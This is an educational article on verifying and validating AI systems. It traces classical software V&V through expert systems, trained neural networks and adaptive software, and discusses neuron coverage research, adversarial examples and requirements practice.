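# Verification and Validation of AI Systems: From Expert Systems to Learned and Adaptive Software

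## What verification and validation mean, and the three kinds of AI they have been applied to

Verification and validation (V&V) are the two main kinds of checking that engineers do before people rely on software. Engineers verify that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do, and validate that it meets its users' real needs. They developed both practices for ordinary programs, which a programmer writes line by line, and since the 1980s they have tried to apply them to artificial intelligence (AI). They began with expert systems, which give advice by applying rules taken from human experts. Later they turned to neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on data, and to adaptive software, which keeps changing its own parameters while in use.

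### Definitions

Most engineers learn that verification means building the system right and validation means building the right system. Preece, in *Building the Right System Right*, credits this wording to Boehm (1984), in *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications*. The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives Boehm's wording as questions for the developer, "am I building the product right?" and "am I building the right product?" Writers on expert systems sometimes took the definitions secondhand. O'Keefe and O'Leary (1993), in *Expert system verification and validation*, credit a 1987 article by O'Keefe and two colleagues. The Latin roots also help a little, since "verification" comes from the word for truth and "validation" from the word for being worth something, as a committee on Space Shuttle software pointed out in National Academies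 Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*.

Authors disagree about the definitions behind the formulas. Lydiard (1992), in *Overview of current practice and research initiatives for the verification and validation*, which covers knowledge-based systems (another name for expert systems), complained that authors used the terms interchangeably and that each redefined them. Collofello (1988), in *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation*, defines validation as evaluating finished software to make sure that it is free from failures and complies with its requirements. Preece separates written requirements from the users' actual requirements, and reserves validation for the latter. The difference matters when a team builds faithfully from a mistaken requirements document. The software then passes both verification and validation under Collofello's definition,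 read literally, but fails validation under Preece's. Preece's definition is more useful, and it fits Boehm's earlier argument in *Software Engineering* (1979) that engineers are responsible for making sure a specification is sensible as well as for turning it into a correct program.

*Quality Measures and Assurance for AI Software* (Rushby, 1988), a report for NASA, describes a strict form of verification in which each level of specification, and the code itself, must implement the level above "fully and exclusively", with nothing missing and nothing extra. This requires traceability, the ability to link every requirement to code and tests and every piece of code back to a requirement.

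The purpose of software determines how strict its validation can be. A compiler, which translates a programming language into machine instructions, is invalid if it mistranslates even one legal program. O'Keefe and O'Leary contrast compilers with models, such as a forecast of the economy or a set of rules imitating a tax adviser. Because no model matches reality perfectly, builders can only judge a model valid for a particular purpose, and it may be useless for another.

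### Five levels of quality

O'Keefe and O'Leary treat V&V as the lowest two levels of a five-level hierarchy: verification, validation, credibility, assessment and evaluation. If a program advises companies on tax, its developers verify that it follows its specification and validate that its advice is sound. Credibility is how much the accountants believe the program, and they may well distrust it even when it is right. Assessment covers how well the program suits its users apart from the correctness of its advice, including its dialogue with them, its response time and its security. Evaluation concerns whether the program is worth the money to the company.

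Each level depends on the one below, so a program that gives unsound advice is unlikely to prove worthwhile. Users can still be fooled for a while, and O'Keefe and O'Leary warn that a beautiful interface may lead them to trust a badly validated system that gives wrong advice quickly. They also note that different professions have focused on different levels. Programmers rarely went beyond the bottom two, builders of statistical and economic models cared about validation and credibility, and managers often cared only about assessment and evaluation.

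AI developers now use "evaluation" for almost any test of what a model can do, though most such tests count as validation in this scheme. O'Keefe and O'Leary already complained about this confusion of terms in 1993.

### An ordinary program, from request to acceptance

Software managers in the 1970s divided a project into six stages, together called the software life cycle. *Perspectives on Software Engineering* (1978) describes them as requirements analysis, specification, design, coding, testing, and operation with maintenance. In the waterfall version, work moves forward from one stage to the next, with some feedback between neighbouring stages. Rushby explains that each stage produces a document used to judge that stage and guide the next. A program that calculates fines for overdue library books is small enough to follow through every stage.

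The requirement is the library's own informal statement that borrowers should pay for late books, but not for days when the library was shut. *Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (Adrion, Branstad and Cherniavsky, 1982) recommends writing the first test cases at this point, with the expected answers, because a requirement that nobody can turn into a test is too vague to build from. Boehm quotes an example of such a requirement from 1961: "The program shall satisfactorily process all input traffic presented to it." The evidence from this stage is the requirements document, notes from its review, the first test cases, and a test plan covering the schedule, the methods and the criteria for passing.

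In the specification an analyst makes the request exact. The fine is 20 cents for each open day after the due date, up to a ceiling of \$10. For a book that is $d$ open days late, the fine in dollars is

$$f(d) = \min(0.20\,d,\ 10).$$

A reviewer now traces each clause back to the requirement and finds no source for the ceiling. Under the word "exclusively" in Rushby's definition, the ceiling must be removed unless the library wants it. The library wants to keep it, so it adds a sentence to the requirement. The review produces a table of links between the two documents and a record of the change.

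The designer splits the program into two modules, one that counts open days from a calendar and one that computes the fine. Colleagues then hold a walk-through, a meeting in which they work a few simple cases through the design by hand. One case is a book returned three days early, which gives a count of minus three and a fine of minus 60 cents. The designer adds a rule that the count never falls below zero, and the minutes of the meeting and the corrected design go into the file.

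Next the programmer writes the code, and a team inspects it. Adrion and colleagues describe an inspection as a step-by-step reading against a fixed list of criteria, including errors that programmers have often made. The developer usually reads the code aloud, and finds many mistakes just by doing so. The moderator and the other three to six team members should not be directly involved in the development. The team's list of defects and fixes is the evidence.

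Testers run the program for the first time at this stage. They need the program, a description of the possible inputs, the expected behaviour, and a way to observe the actual behaviour and compare it with the expected behaviour. The expected behaviour is often the hardest of these to get. An "oracle" is a source that can supply the right output for any input, and here a pocket calculator is enough. Functional tests come from the specification alone. For example, 0, 1, 50 and 51 days late should give fines of \$0, \$0.20, \$10 and \$10. Structural tests come from the code and exercise each path through it, including the one that applies the ceiling. Structural coverage is the share of the program's internal structure that a set of tests has exercised. The testers test each module alone, then both together, then the whole system. They file the test data, the results, the coverage figures and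 a report on what works and what does not.

Passing all these tests would not prove a typical program correct. Adrion and colleagues point out that the only kind of testing that would is running the program on every possible input, and there are usually far too many inputs to try. The fine module is a rare case where someone could nearly try them all.

In the last step, acceptance, the librarians try the program on real accounts and find that it has fined several children. The library never fines children, but nobody had mentioned this. The verification was sound, because the program meets its specification exactly, but the program still doesn't do what the library needs. Fixing this small omission takes a lot of work, because the requirement, specification, design and code must all be changed and checked again. Testers then do regression testing, which means repeating the stored test cases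 to see whether the change broke anything that used to work. The signed acceptance record and the preserved test cases matter long after delivery. Adrion and colleagues put maintenance at over half of a software system's lifetime cost.

Buyers of critical systems often want a separate group to check them. According to the committee on Space Shuttle software, an independent group has its own staff and tools, its own management, and its own budget. In the US Navy's Trident submarine programme, one naval laboratory wrote the software and another did the independent verification and validation.

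### Expert systems

An expert system has two main parts, as Buchanan and Shortliffe (1984), in *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, explain. The knowledge base holds facts and rules about a subject. The inference engine is a general program that applies them to a case. For a waterworks that wants early warning of pump failures, two of the rules might be:

- IF the vibration is high AND the bearing temperature is rising, THEN the bearing is worn.
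- IF the bearing is worn AND there is no standby pump, THEN repair the pump tonight.

In forward chaining, the engine starts from the data. Given high vibration and a rising temperature, it adds "the bearing is worn" to its facts, and if there is no standby pump, it then recommends a repair. In backward chaining, the engine starts from a goal, such as determining whether to repair the pump tonight, and searches for a rule with that conclusion. That rule depends on the bearing being worn, so the engine looks for a rule that concludes this, and finally asks the operator for the vibration reading. MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised physicians on infections, used mainly backward chaining.

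The engine contains nothing specific to pumps, so a developer can buy one ready-made, in a package called a shell, and supply only the rules. O'Keefe and O'Leary observe that developers then assume the shell's maker has already verified the engine, so they put their own effort into the knowledge base.

### Neural networks

A neural network could do part of the same job with no rules about bearings. Its building block is a unit that multiplies each input by a number, the weight, adds the results and squeezes the sum into a fixed range. With vibration $x_1$ and temperature $x_2$, both on a scale from 0 to 1, a single unit computes

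$$y = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)}}$$

and the engineers read $y$ as the probability of a worn bearing. They might raise an alarm whenever it exceeds 0.5. A full network has many units in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as inputs to the next, and the largest networks have many billions of weights.

Nobody chooses the weights by hand. The engineers collect past readings together with what the fitters found on opening each pump, and a training program adjusts the weights to bring the outputs closer to the findings. Say the weights start at $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$, with $b = -2.5$. A pump with readings of 0.9 and 0.8 gets a score of about 0.52, an alarm, but the fitters found its bearing sound, so the target $t$ was 0. The usual correction is

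$$w_i \leftarrow w_i - \eta\,(y-t)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step and $b$ changes in the same way with $x_i$ replaced by 1. With $\eta = 0.5$ the weights become about 1.76 and 0.79, $b$ becomes about −2.76, and the score for the same pump drops to 0.37. Training consists of a great many such steps. In a network with several layers, a procedure called backpropagation works out each weight's share of the error.

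The engineers keep some records out of training and use them as test data, to see how the network does on pumps it has not seen. They often keep out another batch for comparing designs and deciding when to stop training. They call this batch the validation set, which is confusing because good results on it do not show that the network meets users' needs, the other meaning of validation.

A neural network that forms part of a larger system is a learned component, which means its behaviour comes from training on data rather than from a programmer. The software around it, which might read sensors or sound an alarm, is usually ordinary code.

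### Frozen and adaptive

Most networks have their weights frozen before anyone uses them, so the weights in service are the ones the engineers tested. A chatbot with frozen weights can still answer differently as a conversation goes on, because the earlier turns are part of its input. A developer may also retrain a network and release the result as a new version, but each version is itself frozen.

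Adaptive software keeps adjusting while in use. Engineers call this online learning when the software is a neural network. Suppose the correction just described happened at the waterworks a month after installation, and a second pump has readings of 1.0 and 0.9. With the tested weights, this pump scores 0.60 and sets off the alarm. After that one correction, which a different pump prompted, it scores 0.43 and does not set off the alarm, even though the program code is unchanged. Adaptive software need not be a neural network. An aircraft's flight controller, for example, can adapt by changing a few numbers that set how strongly it responds to an error.

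### Chronology

- 1970s: The MYCIN project got under way at Stanford around 1972. Software managers adopted the life cycle, and in 1979 Boehm published *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications*.
- 1980s: Expert systems spread through business and industry. The US government issued NIST's *Guideline for Lifecycle Validation, Verification, and Testing of Computer Software* (1983) for conventional programs. Checks on expert systems lagged behind: Balci and Smith (1986), in *Validation of Expert System Performance*, called most of the validation done so far ad hoc and informal, and some of it of dubious value.
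- 1990s: Surveys and tools for checking expert systems multiplied. Even road engineers took an interest, and Wentworth, Knauss and Aougab worked on the problem for the US Federal Highway Administration from 1993 to 1995. By the end of the decade NASA had begun flying neural networks in a modified F-15 fighter.
- 2000s: The F-15 programme moved on to networks that adapted in flight, and researchers took up the verification of adaptive controllers.
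- 2010s: Deep networks, meaning networks with many layers, took over image recognition from 2012. Later in the decade researchers built tools to prove properties of trained networks.
- 2020 to 2026: In 2020 the European aviation regulator introduced learning assurance, its term for planned evidence that data, training and the resulting model are fit for their purpose. Chatbots built on large language models, networks trained on vast amounts of text, reached the general public from late 2022. By 2026 such models were also working as agents that write and run software themselves.

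## Where the classical methods strain, first with rules and then with learned components

The checks on the library program worked because the program had several properties that nobody had to mention. Someone could write down what it should do. Each requirement had its own piece of code that a colleague could read and understand. Testers could reach every branch. If the program charged correctly for books 20 and 30 days late, it would almost certainly charge correctly for books 25 days late. Rule bases have only some of these properties, and neural networks have hardly any.

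| Classical step | What it assumes | In a rule base | In a trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written requirement | Someone can state the right behaviour before building starts | Experts often can't state it, and developers discover it as they build | Engineers supply examples in place of a statement |
| Traceability | Each requirement has its own code | Developers can trace a rule to its source, but advice usually comes from several rules together | Nearly every weight affects nearly every output |
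| Code review | A person who reads the code will understand what it does | Readers can follow single rules but not their combined effect | Readers can see all the arithmetic but can't follow it |
| Structural coverage | Faults sit in particular parts of the code, which tests can reach | Testers can count the rules that fired, but can't try every order of firing | One test usually runs every line |
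| Inference to nearby inputs | Similar inputs get similar treatment | This fails at cut-offs and where rules compete | This fails in places that nobody can see in advance |

### Written requirements

The librarians remembered only at acceptance that they never fine children, and Rushby calls requirements that surface so late "ruinously expensive" to add. The life cycle therefore depends on having good requirements early, which expert systems often lacked. Rushby quotes Green and Keyes, who wrote one of the few early papers on the subject and reported that requirements were often nonexistent, imprecise or rapidly changing. Some buyers left them out on purpose as too constraining or not worth the cost. Green and Keyes also described a vicious circle in which customers did not ask for V&V because nobody knew how to do it, and nobody learned how because no customer asked.

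Some of this was haste, but a deeper reason was that an expert system, as O'Keefe and O'Leary argue, is both a piece of software and a model of human expertise. Under the waterworks rule, for example, high vibration and a rising temperature mean a worn bearing. If the inference engine applies this rule flawlessly, the software is correct, but the model is still wrong, because any experienced fitter knows that on a newly installed pump the same signs usually mean a crooked shaft. O'Keefe and O'Leary think it is difficult, perhaps impossible, to separate the two, since the same rule is both a line of the program and a claim about pumps.

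A full specification of the model would have to state what the expert knows, and finding that out is most of the project. The developers usually had to become near-experts, often in a task that nobody had programmed before. They worked "middle-out", starting with a prototype that covered a few cases and extending it as they came to understand the decision better. The computer scientist David Parnas, whom Rushby also quotes, was more critical of this approach. In his account, developers add a new rule whenever they meet a case that the old rules don't handle, and usually end up with a program whose behaviour they understand poorly.

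A system that grows this way has no obvious point at which to validate it. Its failures may also go unnoticed. Rushby points out that almost any output can look reasonable to users who don't know the right one, and that the mistake may be discovered only when someone performs an autopsy or strips down an engine. He proposes separating the requirements that developers can state precisely from those they can't, so that testers can at least start with the precise ones.

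Engineers tend to choose neural networks for tasks where they can't write the rules themselves. Nobody can list the pixel patterns that show a moose on the road, so engineers collect pictures, label them and train a network. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) explains that developers can then influence the network's rules only indirectly, by changing the training data, the input features or the network's design.

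The training data are in effect the requirement, but an unstated one. They settle what the network should do with the pictures in the collection and leave everything else open. The pictures alone don't show which of their regularities the engineers intended. In *Safely Entering the Deep*, Borg, Englund and colleagues (2018) describe an example from their workshops with the Swedish vehicle industry, where car and truck makers discussed a camera that detects animals. A truck maker might want to reuse pictures taken from a car, but the truck's camera sits much higher. If all the pictures come from car height, the network may work only at that height, although no document mentions height.

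Mistakes in the training data become mistakes in the requirement. Pei and colleagues tested a way to find such mistakes using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labelled 30% of the nines as ones and trained a network on the altered data. They then generated images that this network classified as ones and a correctly trained network classified as nines, and searched for the training images most similar to them. This identified 95.6% of the mislabelled digits. However, they had a network trained on correct labels for comparison, which a team looking for bad labels in its only dataset would not have.

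### Traceability and code review

Developers of a rule base can trace each rule to the expert or manual it came from, and delete any rule that has no source. But the important requirements concern the system's advice rather than any single rule. Rushby's example is a requirement to diagnose a machine's faults as competently as the factory's own experts. All the rules serve that requirement together, so a reviewer learns very little from a table linking it to every rule. Green and Keyes add that developers who work from a prototype usually write no intermediate specifications through which to trace anything.

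In a neural network, the links between requirements and their implementation disappear altogether. The waterworks engineers corrected their single-unit network after a false alarm, and the absence of an alarm for that pump could be called a requirement. But no single number implements it. The correction changed both weights and $b$, and it also silenced the alarm for a different pump. In a larger network, every weight is the result of many small adjustments from different examples. Tracing a requirement therefore leads to weights throughout the network, and tracing any one of those weights back leads to most of the training data.

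This makes the "exclusively" in Rushby's definition unworkable, as well as the "fully". A reviewer could spot that nobody had asked for the \$10 ceiling on library fines because it was written down, but looking at a network's weights will not reveal an extra behavior it learned from its data. In response, NASA's guidance on neural networks, edited by Brian Taylor, put training data and network design under the same record-keeping as code.

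Code review also works less well on rule bases, even though a fitter who has never programmed can read a rule about bearings and object to it. Rushby observed that reviewers and automatic tools catch many errors in ordinary programs because programmers state their intentions twice. If a programmer declares that a variable holds a whole number and later puts text in it, one of the two must be a mistake. The rule languages of the 1980s had very little of this redundancy, so almost any set of grammatical rules made a plausible knowledge base.

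The reviewer also had to know how the engine worked. Interpreters for Prolog, a popular logic programming language, left out a step called the occurs check to run faster, and without it they could draw conclusions that didn't follow from the rules. Anyone who read the rules as plain logic could therefore be wrong about what the system would conclude.

*Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021), a white paper from the Austrian inspection company TÜV Austria and the University of Linz, calls neural networks "glass boxes" rather than the usual "black boxes", because anyone with access can look inside and reproduce every operation. But the operations interact in such complicated ways that no human can comprehend the decision as a whole. Borg and colleagues mention networks with hundreds of millions of weights. Reading just 100 million of them at one per second would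 take an inspection team more than three years without a break, and the team still wouldn't know how the network recognizes an object such as a moose.

This matters for certification because ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, calls for software inspections and structural coverage. Borg and colleagues conclude that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing don't apply to deep networks, and they doubt small amendments to the standard could fix this.

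### Structural coverage

Tests of an ordinary program can aim to cover every statement, every outcome of every decision, or, most strictly, every path. A rule base has no explicit flow of control, so Rushby argues that "path" has no meaning there. In place of the two easier standards, he suggests that each rule should fire at least once during testing or, more strictly, that it should fire in some tests and not in others. He leaves the testing of combinations to future research.

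Combinations matter because the order in which rules fire can change the answer. Suppose that the waterworks has these two rules:

- IF the bearing is worn AND there is no standby pump, THEN repair the pump tonight.
- IF the bearing is worn AND there is no spare bearing in stock, THEN run the pump at half speed.

When the bearing is worn and there is neither a standby pump nor a spare bearing, both rules apply, and the engine's conflict-resolution strategy determines which one it uses. If it takes the first rule in the list, it recommends a repair for which the staff have no part. Reversing the order of the two rules, without changing either one, makes it recommend running the pump at half speed instead. A tester who tried each rule on a separate case would reach full rule coverage without seeing the problem. Ten rules ready to fire at once can be ordered in over 3.6 million ways.

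Rushby wanted the makers of shells to add a test mode in which the engine would explore every successful line of reasoning instead of stopping at the first, as it normally does. No shell had such a mode at the time, so he suggested the weaker method of repeating each test under every conflict-resolution strategy the shell offered. Different answers don't necessarily indicate an error, since two answers may be equally acceptable, but someone needs to check them.

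Code coverage is easy to achieve for neural networks, but it is almost useless for judging how thoroughly they have been tested. The code that runs a typical network is a short set of loops that multiply, add and apply activation functions layer by layer. This code has no branches that depend on the input, so the first input runs all of it. Pei and colleagues found that a single randomly chosen input executed 100% of the code in most of the real systems they tested.

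Conventional programs behave differently. Rushby reports an experiment on ten of them, with between 12 and 102 branches each, in which random test sets averaging about 13 cases exercised 92.8% of the branches. The testers then knew to look next at the remaining 7.2%.

### Neuron coverage

Pei and colleagues proposed to count neurons (the units of the network) where testers of ordinary programs count lines. A neuron counts as covered if its output exceeds some threshold $t$ for at least one input in the test set $T$. For a network with $N$ neurons, neuron coverage is

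$$NC(T) = \frac{\text{number of neurons } n \text{ with } \mathrm{out}(n,x) > t \text{ for some } x \in T}{N}.$$

They reasoned that each neuron tends to respond to a different feature, so an inactive neuron suggests that the tests have not exercised some of the network's learned rules. Ten random inputs achieved 100% code coverage for every network they measured, but with an activation threshold of 0.75, neuron coverage ranged from 0.3% for a network that classifies everyday photographs to 33.1% for one that reads digits. Even the full set of 10,000 test digits activated only 57.7% to 83.6% of the neurons, depending on the network.

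They also built a tool, DeepXplore, to raise the figure. It takes several networks that do the same job and starts from an ordinary input on which they agree. It then calculates how small changes to the input would affect the outputs, and keeps changing the input to make one network disagree with the others while also activating neurons that earlier tests left inactive. The disagreement stands in for an oracle, because if one driving network steers left and the others steer right, at least one of them is probably wrong. This method misses mistakes that all the networks share. Pei and colleagues used it to find thousands of errors in 15 networks with 132,057 neurons in total. Adding some of the new inputs to the training data improved accuracy by up to 3%.

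It is less clear that the coverage goal helped the tool find faults. Pei and colleagues ran the tool on 2,000 digits three times with the goal on and three times with it off. With the goal on, coverage was only a little over one percentage point higher, and the tool found 10% to 14% fewer disagreements (776 against 871 in the first comparison). They argue that this is a good trade because the inputs were more varied, and many disagreements may be slight variations of one mistake. Their argument is reasonable, but the experiment doesn't show that raising coverage reveals more faults.

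The motivating example for neuron coverage is a photograph of a clown that a network might take for a car because it contains both a nose and a lot of red. The example is an odd choice because neuron coverage counts neurons one at a time. A red car and an ordinary face would together activate the neurons for red and for noses, leaving the combination in the clown photograph untested. Rule coverage could also miss untested combinations of rules.

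Other researchers soon tested the idea and were mostly unimpressed. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) suggests that tools of this kind find faults because they search for inputs that fool the network, and that high coverage contributes little. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, went further and found that raising neuron coverage made test sets worse. The test sets detected fewer defects, their inputs looked less natural, and the networks' answers were skewed towards some classes.

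Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, compared coverage-guided tests with gradient-based ones, which search directly for wrong answers and ignore coverage. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated the comparison. The gradient-based methods found more defects, and retraining a network on the coverage-guided tests made it no more robust than retraining on the others. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) examined coverage more directly, by drawing subsets of test inputs and calculating the correlation between the faults each subset revealed and its score on seven coverage criteria, including the original one. It concluded that coverage was not a good indicator of fault detection.

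By then there were many rival criteria, and researchers were still arguing over them in 2026. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examined a leading one called Neural Coverage, which Yuan and colleagues had introduced in 2023. It drops the threshold and measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary. Kim and colleagues show that this is a problem because the measure can fall when tests are added, even though the larger set includes every test in the smaller one. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5.

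Yuan and colleagues had patched this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but that makes the order of the tests matter. The final score is 62.5 if the tester runs the two milder tests first, because they then count, and 100 if the tester runs them last. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that reordering alone lowered the score by up to 10.42%. The measure also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop.

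In defence of coverage in general, Kim and colleagues argue that nobody should expect it to track the number of faults too closely. A test set made entirely of trick images may reveal many failures but cover little, and one that covers all the normal cases may reveal none. This softens the negative results somewhat, because studies in this field usually count trick images as the faults. Still, testers of ordinary software measure coverage because they hope that high coverage makes undiscovered faults less likely, and after nine years nobody seems to have shown that for neuron coverage.

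### Nearby inputs and adversarial examples

Testers can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs and must infer how the software will behave on the rest. Rushby warned that this inference was very risky for AI software, because very similar inputs could produce "wildly different outputs". One cause in a rule base is competition between rules, since a small change in the facts can bring in a rule that outranks the one that fired before. Cut-offs are another cause, because if "high" vibration means anything above 0.80, readings of 0.79 and 0.81 may lead to opposite advice.

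Rushby's remedy was to take the existing test cases, change the inputs slightly and check whether the answers changed sharply. This takes little effort, which matters when experts have to judge each original case by hand. The developers of MYCIN similarly varied the numbers that expressed their confidence in each rule, and found that the exact values made little difference. A sharp change in the answer isn't always a fault, because patients with nearly the same symptoms sometimes have different diseases, but the tester can look up which rule caused the change.

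Networks have a worse version of the problem. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a network gets it wrong, though a person would see no difference. In symbols, the network $F$ classifies an image $x$ correctly, and the attacker finds a change $\delta$ such that

$$F(x+\delta) \neq F(x), \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for every pixel } i,$$

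where $\varepsilon$ is too small for the eye to notice.

A single unit is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose it detects animals in pictures of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight is either 0.05 or −0.05. For a picture of an empty road, the weighted sum is −2, which gives a score of 0.12, so there is no alarm. The attacker then brightens each pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and darkens each of the others by 0.01. Each change raises the sum by only 0.0005, but all 10,000 together raise it by 5. The sum is now 3 and the score is 0.95, so the car brakes for an animal that isn't there.

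If a tester randomly raises or lowers each of the same pixels by 0.01, the changes nearly cancel, and the sum typically moves by about 0.05. The tester could try a million random neighbours of the picture without seeing a false alarm, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that the whole neighbourhood was safe. Real networks are far more complicated than this one unit, but they also add up many small terms.

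Failures of this kind don't require an attacker, since a change in lighting as ordinary as a passing cloud could cause one. Pei and colleagues tested driving networks based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design. One network correctly steered left on a picture of a road, but steered right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same picture.

Engineers who test networks usually rely on a statistical inference instead. Winter and colleagues explain that it requires the test data and the future data to come independently from the same unchanging real-world process. The error rate on the test data is then a fair estimate of the error rate in use. This argument is sound and useful, but it supports a conclusion only about the average. It does not show that the network will handle any particular picture, or the pictures close to it, correctly. It also does not apply when an attacker chooses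 the pictures or when the world has changed since the engineers collected their data.

### The 2018 review and later work on requirements

Borg and colleagues surveyed how far researchers had got with these problems by 2018. They started from 14 papers and followed references and citations for five rounds, which brought the total to 64. Most of the papers fell into two clusters: 29 from 2002 to 2007, largely about neural networks in adaptive flight controllers, and 25 from 2013 to 2016, largely about cars. They sorted the problems in these papers into seven categories and the proposed solutions into five (formal methods, control theory, probabilistic methods, test case design and process guidelines), then checked which solutions addressed which problems.

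Transparency, the problem of seeing why a network does what it does, had the most solutions. There were none for requirements specification or for systems engineering, which here means fitting learned and ordinary components together.

The gap may be partly an artefact of the search, because the team excluded papers on requirements engineering that did not also cover V&V or safety analysis, and those papers could have addressed the problem. The finding is more believable because practitioners raised the same complaint. At the team's six industry workshops, some participants asked for a formal or semi-formal way to write safety requirements for networks, and defining verifiable low-level requirements came up as one of the greatest challenges.

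The team also surveyed 49 practitioners in the summer of 2017, most of them from the car and aerospace industries. The most common rating for requirements specification was "extremely important", although robustness ranked highest, with 29 respondents giving it that rating. Only ten thought their own organisation was well prepared. The respondents were volunteers, and none claimed to be an expert in machine learning, so these figures are a rough guide to opinion at best.

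Researchers have since taken up the missing subject, but they still describe it as a problem. Peng, Heyn and Horkoff (2025), in *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements*, looked for requirements in the model cards and data sheets that many teams already write to describe their models and datasets. They report that what they found can be put into three established formats for requirements. This seems a practical way to expose hidden assumptions such as the camera height, provided that somebody wrote them down. But it comes late, since a model card normally describes a model that already exists.

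Maffey (2026), in *Quality Model for Machine Learning Components*, points out that in many organisations the people who train the model never see the requirements of the larger system, because nobody treats the model as a software component. As a result, they test little besides accuracy. A model that shares a computer with other programs, for example, needs limits on its running time and memory, but its developers may never hear of them. Maffey offers a common list of qualities that developers and system engineers can use to negotiate requirements. This part of the problem isn't hard because of neural networks, and a well-run team could probably have solved it in 2018.

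The most recent proposal addresses traceability. *Integrating High-Level Requirements to Low-Level Tests with Machine-Readable V&V Specifications* (2026) reviews earlier work on testing machine learning and finds plenty of advice on what to test, but no machine-checkable chain from a requirement through a metric to a test result. The paper introduces VNVSPEC, a framework in which engineers store these links as data in a file. The links don't refer to the network's weights. Engineers gain the ability to show which test supports which requirement, but they still can't show which part of the network meets it.

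Developers of large language models have written documents that are closer to a classical specification. Anthropic published a "constitution" for its Claude models in 2023, and OpenAI published a "Model Spec" in 2024. Both describe in ordinary English how the models should behave. Testers can compare a conversation with such a document and argue about whether the model complied, which they can't do with training data. But many of the key terms, such as "helpful" and "harmful", call for judgement, much like the word "satisfactorily" in Boehm's 1961 example. Developers also have to train the model to follow the document and then find out how well that worked, because the document doesn't determine the model's behaviour as a design determines a program.

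### How much of this is peculiar to AI

To a considerable extent, large conventional programs have most of the same troubles. Fred Brooks, whom Rushby quotes, thought the hardest single part of building any software system was deciding what to build. O'Keefe and O'Leary cite a 1990 argument by Fox that a small rule base may be easier to verify than a large FORTRAN program, and that large expert systems run into the same verification problems as any large software project. They add only that validation can be harder.

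Test coverage has always been weaker evidence than it sounds. A program with loops has infinitely many paths, so nobody can test them all. Rushby also notes that two inputs can follow the same path, yet one can fail while the other succeeds. Kim and colleagues concede that testers of conventional software rarely reach 100% coverage, because some targets are impossible to reach and others aren't worth the effort.

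Even in ordinary code, the inference from a tested input to nearby ones can fail. Pei and colleagues give the example of a program with a bug that appears only when the input is 0xdeadbeef, one of more than four billion possible values. Random testing would almost certainly miss it, but a reviewer who reads the line that checks for that value will wonder why it is there. A programmer can then correct the line and see from the surrounding code what else the correction affects. No single line of code causes a network's adversarial examples, and engineers who retrain the network to remove one have to test everything else again to learn what they changed.

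## Extending the ordinary software life cycle to AI

The simplest response to these problems is to keep the ordinary software life cycle and add whatever it lacks for AI. An expert system or a neural network is still software, and its developers can make the same mistakes as other developers, such as losing track of versions, skipping the requirements or testing too little.

When NASA and IBM surveyed expert-system projects around 1990, fewer than half had any written requirements. Over 60% reported particular trouble measuring test coverage, but follow-up interviews showed that many developers did not know the existing techniques for doing so. French, Culbert and Hamilton describe these findings in *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation* and suggest that one reason was that many of the developers were subject-matter experts with little programming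 experience. Such teams had hardly tried ordinary V&V, so they had not reached its limits.

Ordinary documentation can prevent some failures of neural networks. If a truck maker reuses pictures from a car's camera, for example, a line in a document giving the camera's height would be enough to reveal the mismatch. Most of the code around a network is conventional, so classical methods still work there. Where a classical step fails, engineers can often replace it with one that serves a similar purpose. For instance, since nobody can usefully review a hundred million weights, engineers can review the training data instead.

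### Nine stages for an expert system

Buchanan and Shortliffe drew up an early plan of this kind from their work on MYCIN. In *The Problem of Evaluation*, a later chapter of their 1984 book, they divide the life of an expert system into nine stages:

1. Design the system, stating its long-range goals and how to measure success or failure.
2. Build a prototype that handles a few special cases, to show that the approach is feasible.
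3. Run informal test cases, ask the experts and future users what they think, and refine the rules. This may go on for years.
4. Formally evaluate the system's advice on randomly selected cases.
5. Formally evaluate whether the intended users accept the system.
6. Run it for an extended period in one real setting.
7. Measure its usefulness on a large scale, including its efficiency and cost.
8. Change the program so that it can be distributed widely, for instance by making it run on a smaller machine.
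9. Release it, with firm plans for keeping the knowledge base up to date.

This is a compromise with the "middle-out" style of development. In stage 3 the developers can discover the rules as they go, but they have already committed to a measure of success, and their system must later handle cases they didn't choose. The early commitment also affects the design. If the users will need explanations, for example, the developers have to store the knowledge in a form the program can explain.

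The order of the stages helps developers locate the cause of a failure. If physicians reject a system that has passed stage 4, the developers can assume the advice is good and look for the problem in the dialogue or the hardware. If the system fails stage 4, they go back to stage 3 and improve the rules.

In 1984, Buchanan and Shortliffe wrote that many systems never got past stage 3. Their main examples of systems that reached stage 4 were MYCIN and PROSPECTOR, a program for mineral exploration. They knew of essentially no system that had gone through a formal evaluation at stage 5.

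The plan also has no stage for writing a specification. Stage 1 produces goals and measures that a tester can use at stage 4, but a reviewer deciding whether a particular rule belongs in the system has nothing to compare it with.

### The NASA and IBM trials

French and colleagues tried to introduce written specifications to expert-system projects at NASA. They began with a four-day workshop that covered more than fifty V&V techniques. A few weeks later they contacted some of the students, and most of those they contacted had not yet had a chance to use any of the techniques. They then worked directly with two projects in mission control.

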